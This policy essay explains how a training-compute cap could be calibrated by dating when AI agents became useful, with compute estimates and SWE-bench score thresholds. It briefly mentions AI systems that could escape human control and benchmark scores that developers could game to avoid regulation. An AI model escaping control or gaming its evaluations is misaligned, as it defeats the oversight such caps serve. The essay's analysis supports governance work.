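# When did AI agents become useful? Choosing a milestone for setting limits on training compute

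## Why a compute cap needs a definition of useful agency

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups have proposed one to prevent the development of systems that could escape human control, while leaving people free to build and use weaker ones. It is hard to set a cap low enough to prevent the dangerous systems without also ruling out tools that people could safely use. One method is to identify when AI agents became useful, estimate how much computation had gone into training them, and set the cap below that amount. Agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. People who define "useful" differently will end up with different caps.

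### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model scores well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. It is an amount, like litres of fuel burnt, rather than a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through an example with the A100, an NVIDIA AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a thousand chips running for ten weeks would perform about 1.9 × 10^24.

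Training leading models of the GPT-4 generation took between 10^25 and 10^26 calculations. Aguirre (2025) estimates in *Keep the Future Human* that everyone on Earth, each doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years to do that many. Because amounts of training compute vary so widely, people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

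Developers train AI models in two stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by training it further on chosen examples or by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Reinforcement learning works especially well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers.

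There is no agreed rule for which of these stages count towards a cap. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, with one small exception, never more than about 14%. That advice is now outdated because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Aguirre would count nearly everything, including data preparation, fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one. A figure for training compute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages it includes.

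### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools (a web browser, a memory, control of a computer) and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. The user states the goal at the start and may not step in again until the end. User involvement varies widely, and Aguirre treats autonomy as a spectrum, from passive systems that only supply information to systems that act without oversight.

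Errors compound over the steps of the loop. Aguirre calculates that each step of a twenty-step task has to be about 97% reliable for the task to succeed half the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about one time in eight. A model can therefore be very good at conversation but very poor as an agent, and a fairly small gain in reliability can make it useful. This gives some reason to look for a moment when agents became useful, but that moment comes sooner for short tasks than for long ones, so no single date will be right for all tasks.

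### Tools without autonomous agents

Permitting some AI and excluding the rest requires a way to tell them apart, and Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, has given a fairly detailed one. On this account, the gravest risks come from systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing those tasks well). Many existing systems lack at least one of these. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only within one narrow job. GPT-4 was general, but Aguirre does not class it as strongly autonomous.

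Aguirre calls the alternative "Tool AI", meaning AI that remains a tool people can control. To keep control, people must stay centrally involved in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. When it acts by itself, someone must also be able to estimate its chance of failure numerically and justify the estimate, as engineers do for aircraft. Aguirre thinks such tools could deliver nearly everything people want from AI, including faster medical research, though perhaps more slowly than autonomous systems would.

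Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to separate. Pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. Because a scaffold is only software, enforcing a law that allowed the model but banned the scaffold would mean policing what people run on their own computers. A limit on training, by contrast, applies before there is a model to put in a scaffold.

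The main argument for capping compute is that developers know how much they will use before training starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an example treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, would rather limit capabilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. Developers plan large training runs carefully, and they can calculate the total compute beforehand from the size of the model and the quantity of data. Inspectors can also check it from the use of the chips, without seeing the developer's code.

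*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why a compute cap can come too late. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and its files are easy to copy. A government that deleted them could not prove to a rival that no copy survived.

The case for using a compute cap to keep out capable agents has weaknesses. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds at length, want them used to select models for closer scrutiny, and say that thresholds alone should generally not determine what a developer must do. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further, arguing that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, in part because a finished model performs better when given more time to compute each answer. Aguirre calls a compute limit "somewhat blunt" and doubts that one would prevent seriously disruptive general AI unless it were quite low. Aguirre's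 own cap has the less demanding aim of preventing superintelligence, and leaves the dangerous combination below that level to legal liability and licensing.

Barnett sets out two conditions for a compute cap to work. Training a dangerous model must require large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and every model that someone could train below the cap must be harmless. The second condition is a factual claim about what a given amount of compute can produce, so past models provide evidence about it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four recent proposals with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records an older cap of 10^21 FLOP.

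### Four steps from a milestone to a cap

The procedure for getting from that record to a number is simple to state.

1. Choose a milestone, a measurable condition whose first fulfilment will count as the moment AI became usefully agentic.
2. Find the models that met it, and when.
3. Estimate their training compute. The amount that comes out is the calibration point.
4. Subtract a safety margin. In practice this means dividing, so that a calibration point of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a margin of ten give a cap of 2 × 10^24.

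The closest published proposal to this is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes revising a cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, and keeping a "substantial safety margin" because capability tests are imprecise. It doesn't specify which tests to use, and choosing them is most of the difficulty.

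The margin has to cover errors in the estimate and better post-training, since someone may later get more out of a model of the same size. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude for post-training alone. The margin also has to allow for more efficient training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, which would use up a tenfold margin in about two years at the slow end and less than seven months at the fast end. So no fixed margin is safe for long unless regulators keep lowering the cap or, as in MIRI's draft treaty, governments also restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

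Falling compute requirements also mean that step 3 can produce two different answers. In an invented example, the first model to meet a milestone took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and eighteen months later another met it with 10^24. The earlier model is the *first crossing*. It shows when useful agency emerged and how much compute that took at the time. The later model is the *lowest crossing*, meaning the one with the least training compute that had met the milestone by a stated date. It shows how little compute suffices. With the tenfold margin, a cap derived from the first crossing would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would allow the later model.

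The lowest crossing looks like the better guide for setting a cap, though it gives only an upper limit on the true minimum, since the job may be possible with less compute than anyone has tried. It is also the more fragile of the two measures, because a single small model can lower it by being tuned to do well on a particular test, even if the model is not much use for anything else. A small model may also owe its ability to a large one through distillation, in which developers train a "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Whether such a student shows that little compute is enough depends on whether teachers would still be available under the cap. They would be under MIRI's draft, which would let people keep using existing models.

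### What a milestone has to do

A milestone is useful for setting a compute cap only if someone can measure it and date when it was crossed. This is difficult because the result depends on the test conditions. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising an agent's compute budget for a task changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. A milestone such as "the first model to score 50%" therefore identifies a specific model only if the budget is fixed.

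The milestone must also be traceable to particular models, because the procedure needs their training compute. This is difficult with products. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models of different sizes with other software, so a fact about the product cannot easily be attributed to any one model.

It should also be hard to game. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might change a model's benchmark score to avoid regulation without much changing what the model can do. The distortion can also be accidental. If the training data contains test questions, a model may pass without having the ability the test was meant to detect. A false pass makes the calibration point too low and the cap stricter than the evidence warrants.

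The milestone also has to track usefulness, the requirement that tests most often fail to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems tend to do better in tests than in real work, where interfaces are unfamiliar and problems untidy. Controlled tests give a clear date and identify the model, but they can overstate how useful it is. Evidence from actual work is closer to what "useful" means, but it tends to arrive late and to be about products rather than specific models.

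Useful agency also differs from dangerous agency. An agent that reliably repairs software is useful, but Barnett reserves the phrase "catastrophically dangerous" for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help build others that could, or do either after modification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found agents doing more and more useful work and judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Its evidence was published before December 2025 and is now a year old. When MIRI proposed its cap, it similarly thought frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It still set the cap well below the compute used to train them, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

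The cap is calibrated on usefulness because the alternative is to wait for a dangerous model and measure that. Usefulness can be observed safely, and hopefully agents become useful before they become dangerous, though nobody knows how long before. If the gap is wide, a cap at this level gives up a lot of harmless and valuable AI, and Aguirre concedes that there is a case for thinking even human-level autonomous systems are manageable. If the gap is narrow, a tenfold margin may not be much. Some dangers also don't depend on autonomy. For example, a passive system could do harm by explaining how to make a biological weapon.

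Five milestones are serious candidates. The first is a score on a software engineering benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems with solutions that a computer can check. The second is how well agents operate a computer through its windows, menus and forms, compared with people. The third is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The fourth, a more demanding standard, is whether people accept the work an agent hands in. The fifth is the widespread adoption of coding agents by programmers, on the assumption that they would not keep using something that did not help.

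## How much compute trained the first capable agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models, so almost every figure for a capable agent is an outside estimate. Most estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models. By about mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, including most of the early candidates for a useful agent.

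Many of those candidates probably took between 2 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek's open-weight models took roughly a tenth as much, and xAI's Grok models roughly ten times as much. The last column gives Epoch's confidence label for each estimate that has one.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and duration | Low precision |
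| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data | High precision |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | Parameters and data | Good: two methods agree |
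| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 plus reinforcement learning | Fair: the added part is rough |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, duration and company statements | High precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Statements about cost | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or about 1 to 7 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores, or chips and duration | Low: the methods conflict |
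| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No figure, probably above 10^25 | Likely base model | Speculative |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch's summary figure | Approximate |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No figure, probably below GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's priorities and constraints | Uncertain |
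| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 | Informal guess from likely size | Very low |

It is hard to say how wide the error bars are. The documentation for Epoch AI's database defines a similar scale numerically. With 90% confidence, "confident" estimates are within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Taken literally, a factor of 31 would put Claude Opus 4 anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27, although Epoch AI thinks it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The two scales also don't quite match, since the documentation classes GPT-4 as speculative. The labels are more useful for ranking the estimates than for calculating with them.

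### Three ways to estimate training compute

The most reliable method is to count the operations. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

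training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developer published both its parameter count and the amount of training data. It has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and rank the model above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rounds the correct figure to 3 × 10^24.

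The second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and its utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of top speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because they spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts DeepSeek-V3's training cost at around $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, which implies about 3 million chip-hours. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed and 30% utilisation, 3 million chip-hours come to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly what the count gives.

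Compute estimates for closed models rely on much worse inputs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That works out at 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, depending mostly on chip utilisation.

Where developers reveal neither the size of the model nor the hardware, Epoch works backwards from test results. It calls this imputation.

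1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, for models of known training compute and for the closed model. The benchmarks include MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute.
3. Find the closed model's score on each curve and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results.

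Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as o1 and o3, which use extra compute to generate reasoning before the answer, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

Epoch AI tested imputation by leaving out one model of known compute at a time and estimating its compute from its scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven published estimates were too high. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. The method overestimates compute for efficient models because they score higher than other models trained with the same compute. All the models in the test were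 open-weight, and the error could be larger for closed models from companies with different training methods.

### Circularity, and a check on it

Imputation is a problem when setting a cap from these numbers. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the first model to pass some milestone. The table lists its training compute as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but that figure is an estimate of how much compute a fairly efficient model would need to match its test scores. Using it to show how much compute competence needs is therefore partly circular. Epoch AI itself warns against including imputed figures in any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

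The circularity is partial but not negligible. Answering exam questions is a different skill from acting as an agent, but the documentation also mentions BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as a possible input, and several of the milestones are based on agents being useful for programming.

Imputation is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. If Anthropic had found a way to train an equally good model with a fifth of the usual compute, the imputed figure would still be close to the usual amount. Imputed figures are therefore no use for finding the lowest crossing, the smallest amount of compute known to be enough, because that depends on identifying such models. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 indirectly have the same weakness, because Epoch reached them by reasoning upwards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

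Training cost provides a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour and 30 to 50% utilisation, a dollar buys between 5 and 9 × 10^17 FLOP. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, the training run used between about 1 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The imputed 3.6 × 10^25 is towards the top of that range, so it may be somewhat high, but an error of a factor of ten looks very unlikely.

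The evidence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is similar. Willison (2025) reproduces a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". The second statement adds little to the first, because at the same prices 10^26 FLOP would have cost at least $110 million. Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from the company's comments.

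These statements come from the company itself, one of them second-hand, and it is unclear which costs they include. They are enough to place both models in the low to middle 10^25s but not to tell which took more compute, so nothing should depend on the difference between 3.4 and 3.6.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's pages imply different amounts of training compute for GPT-4.5. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives an imputed value of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The study converts this only into dollars, but at 30 to 50% utilisation, that hardware would perform between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

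Those extremes combine all the low values or all the high ones, so the true figure is probably well between them. Their geometric mean is about 2.6 × 10^26, four times the imputed figure. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute (2.1 × 10^26), though these rest on guesses about the model's size and data. Even the list with the lower figure mentions GPT-4.5 alongside Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model when discussing the scale of Claude Opus 4.

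The hardware estimate deserves more weight. Epoch AI says it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP. Imputation also infers a model's size from its scores, so it underestimates models that, like GPT-4.5, are disappointing for their size. About 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable working figure, uncertain by a factor of roughly three either way.

GPT-5 came out six months later and was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. It very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The article gives no estimate for GPT-5, but it notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10^25. A figure of about 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 would be consistent with that, but it is a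 guess.

Until around September 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, developers could match a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

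Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Post-training needs many experiments and specially prepared data, experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nicknamed "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". Yet GPT-4.5 had been trained with perhaps five times as much compute.

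A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably have ruled out GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were better suited to agentic work. So a model trained with more compute isn't always a better agent, even within one company. Compute still matters, because reasoning training works only on a strong base model, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

### What counts as training

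The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run of each model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute if the experiments before that run are included, since OpenAI's yearly spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most rules leave out experiments but differ on what else to include, and for some models that choice matters more than any error in the estimates.

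DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports an estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for that stage, which adds 20% to V3's 3 × 10^24, for a total of 3.6 × 10^24. Other developers used far less. Reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute behind its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was under 0.01%.

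The share of training compute that OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning is unknown but was growing quickly. The company said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that o1's reinforcement learning probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its likely base model. At 10%, o3's reinforcement learning would have used as much compute as its pre-training. Compute figures that omit reinforcement learning are nearly right for 2024 models but could be far too low for later ones.

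Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is a harder case. Generating it took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme example. The European Union's AI Act counts this compute. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, did not, and neither do Epoch's totals. A copy of Epoch's database on DataHub, last updated in March 2026, has a separate column for compute spent on distillation or synthetic data, so someone who prefers the broader rule could add it where a figure exists.

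The largest differences come from distillation, because Aguirre's rule includes the teacher's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Under Aguirre's rule, its total is at least 103% of BERT's compute, more than thirty times as much. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, which Epoch AI provisionally estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still in training. Aguirre's rule would add the compute Behemoth had used to each smaller model's total.

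The change of rule does not affect one of the most important figures in the table, the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei said that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model. If that is right, there is no compute from a larger teacher model to add.

Either rule can be reasonable for a cap, depending on whether strong teachers would remain available under it. But regulators can't set a cap using one rule and enforce it using the other. If they based the cap on the compute used in a distilled model's own training and then enforced it with Aguirre's rule, that same model might exceed the cap many times over.

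It also matters whether a base model and its later versions count as one model or several. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model because they share a pre-training run. This is sensible for counting large training runs but awkward for deciding when agents became capable, since the later version may pass a milestone that the earlier one failed.

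### Models since late 2025

Estimates become scarce after the summer of 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A comment in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that developers probably sized Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The commenter adds that reinforcement learning may have used as much again. This is an informed guess based on the chips available at the time, not on disclosed figures.

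No research institute appears to have published a training-compute estimate for the leading closed models released since then. Open-weight models are easier to estimate, because anyone can calculate the compute from the number of active parameters and training tokens when the developer reports both.

The gap has little effect on the first crossings, since most of the candidates date from 2025 or earlier. It matters more for the lowest crossing, because a small closed model from 2026 might do the work of a 2025 agent with far less training compute, and nobody outside the company would know how much it took.

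## Milestone 1: scores on software engineering benchmarks

SWE-bench is the best-known test of programming agents. Developers of leading models have published scores on one version of it since 2024, so it is fairly easy to find out when models first reached a given score. It is much harder to say which score means that an agent has become useful.

### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. The tasks came from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In each case, someone had reported a problem (an "issue") and someone had submitted code to fix it, along with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves properly. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix, and it edits the files without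 ever seeing the tests.

A computer then grades the edited code by running two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests show whether the agent solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after, so these tests show whether the agent broke anything else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups to solve a task. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

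OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue describes a crash in kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the code used the variable kern before giving it a value. An agent would typically find the function, write a short script that triggers the crash, change the code so that kern always has a value, and run the script again. Anthropic published a log of Claude 3.5 Sonnet following this pattern on a SWE-bench task in 12 steps. Some other tasks took more than 100. The hidden test for the SymPy task gives kernS the same input and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). The task is fair because the issue alone contains enough information to write that test.

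Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, the issue described a function that ignored a setting, but code passed the hidden test only if it gave a warning in exact words that appeared nowhere in the issue. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and dropped any task in which one or more reviewers found a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them that August as SWE-bench Verified, the version that developers have mostly used since.

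Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. An agent could score 39% by solving only the 196 quickest tasks, and 91% without solving any of the 45 longest.

### When models passed 33%, 50%, 70% and 80%

The 70% and 80% thresholds have two rows each, because the answer depends on which results count.

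| Threshold | Model and score | Date of result | Scaffold and attempts | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4o, 33.2% | August 2024 | Agentless, one run | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version), 53% | November 2024 | OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 | About 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 70%, unreleased model | o3 preview, 71.7% | December 2024 | Unclear | No figure |
| 70%, released model, no parallel attempts | Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7% | May 2025 | Two simple tools | 5.0 × 10^25 |
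| 80%, parallel attempts | Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2% | May 2025 | Best of several attempts | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 80%, no parallel attempts | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | November 2025 | Anthropic's own | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 |

The first date is when the benchmark was released. OpenAI published GPT-4o's score in the announcement of SWE-bench Verified, but the version of the model it tested was from May 2024. The score came from the best of several open-source scaffolds. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, later scored almost the same, 33.4%.

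That figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), which announced on 22 October that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 49.0%. Anthropic's scaffold gave the model little more than a command line and a file editor. Ten days later, Neubig and Wang (2024) reported 53% for the same model in their own scaffold, in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*. In December, Google's *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* reported 51.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that agent generated hundreds of candidate solutions and chose the best using existing tests and the model's own judgement.

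The date when models crossed 70% is the most disputable. OpenAI announced a preview of o3 on 20 December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* gives its score as 71.7%. But the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 69.1%, according to a comparison by ForgeCode, a maker of coding tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 70.3% in February 2025, but only by making several attempts at each task and ranking them. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives its score without this method as 63.7%. In May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 scored 72.7% and 72.5% without it, and ForgeCode lists 72.1% for codex-1, an OpenAI coding model.

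Claude Sonnet 4 could also pass 80% when it made several attempts in parallel. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* explains that Anthropic discarded the attempts that broke the project's visible tests and used a separate scoring model to choose among the rest. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls this kind of reporting arguably misleading, because users could not access the system that earned the score. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* compiles Anthropic's reported scores. Its first result above 80% without parallel attempts is Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* dates an Opus 4.5 result to 24 November 2025.

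### What moving the threshold does to the calibration point

The calibration point changes little for score thresholds between 33% and 70%. The training compute estimates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 range from 3.6 to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a narrower spread than the likely error in any one of them. A tenfold safety margin would give a cap of roughly 4 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP whichever of these thresholds a regulator chose.

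At a threshold of 80%, the calibration point may jump, depending on whether parallel attempts count. If they don't, the calibration model is Claude Opus 4.5, and the informal guess of its training compute would give a cap of 2 to 5 × 10^25 with the same margin. If they do, the calibration model is Claude Sonnet 4, and the calibration point stays at 5 × 10^25. The rule about attempts therefore changes the cap by a factor of four to ten, while raising the threshold from 33% to 70% changes it by less than a factor of two.

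Better post-training probably explains why scores rose so much with so little extra compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained almost 16 points between June and October 2024 while its price and speed stayed the same, which suggests that Anthropic had not trained a larger model. In this period, a score threshold therefore identifies a date reasonably well but not a distinctive amount of compute.

Models trained with much less compute have since passed all four thresholds. For thresholds up to 70%, the smallest strong candidate is Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them on each token, and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists scores of 70.6% to 71.3% for it in three scaffolds. If Alibaba trained it on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3 had 14.8 trillion), the usual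 formula gives 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP. It would then be the lowest-compute model to pass 33%, 50% and 70%, with around a hundredth of the compute of the first to pass.

The best candidate for 80% is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 86.0% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of independent test results. Alibaba has released the weights of earlier Qwen models of this size. If all 27 billion parameters are active, the same range of tokens gives 2.4 to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both Qwen figures depend on a guess about training data and omit the compute used for reinforcement learning and for any larger model that supplied training examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a firmer comparison. It has the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3 and scored 70.2% in one of the scaffolds that Wizwand covers. If DeepSeek built it on V3's pre-training run, its total training compute is somewhat above 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

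### Why no score marks a natural line

Solving half of these 500 tasks does not mean an agent can do half of a programmer's job, and a different mix of easy and hard tasks would have changed the date when scores crossed each threshold. Scores also depend on both the model and the scaffold. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier subset of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in Anthropic's tests, 53% in Neubig and Wang's, and 38% in the independent runs reported in Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has scores on both sides of two thresholds: 68.4% to 76% with Wizwand's three scaffolds, 77.2% in Anthropic's report, and 82.0% with parallel attempts.

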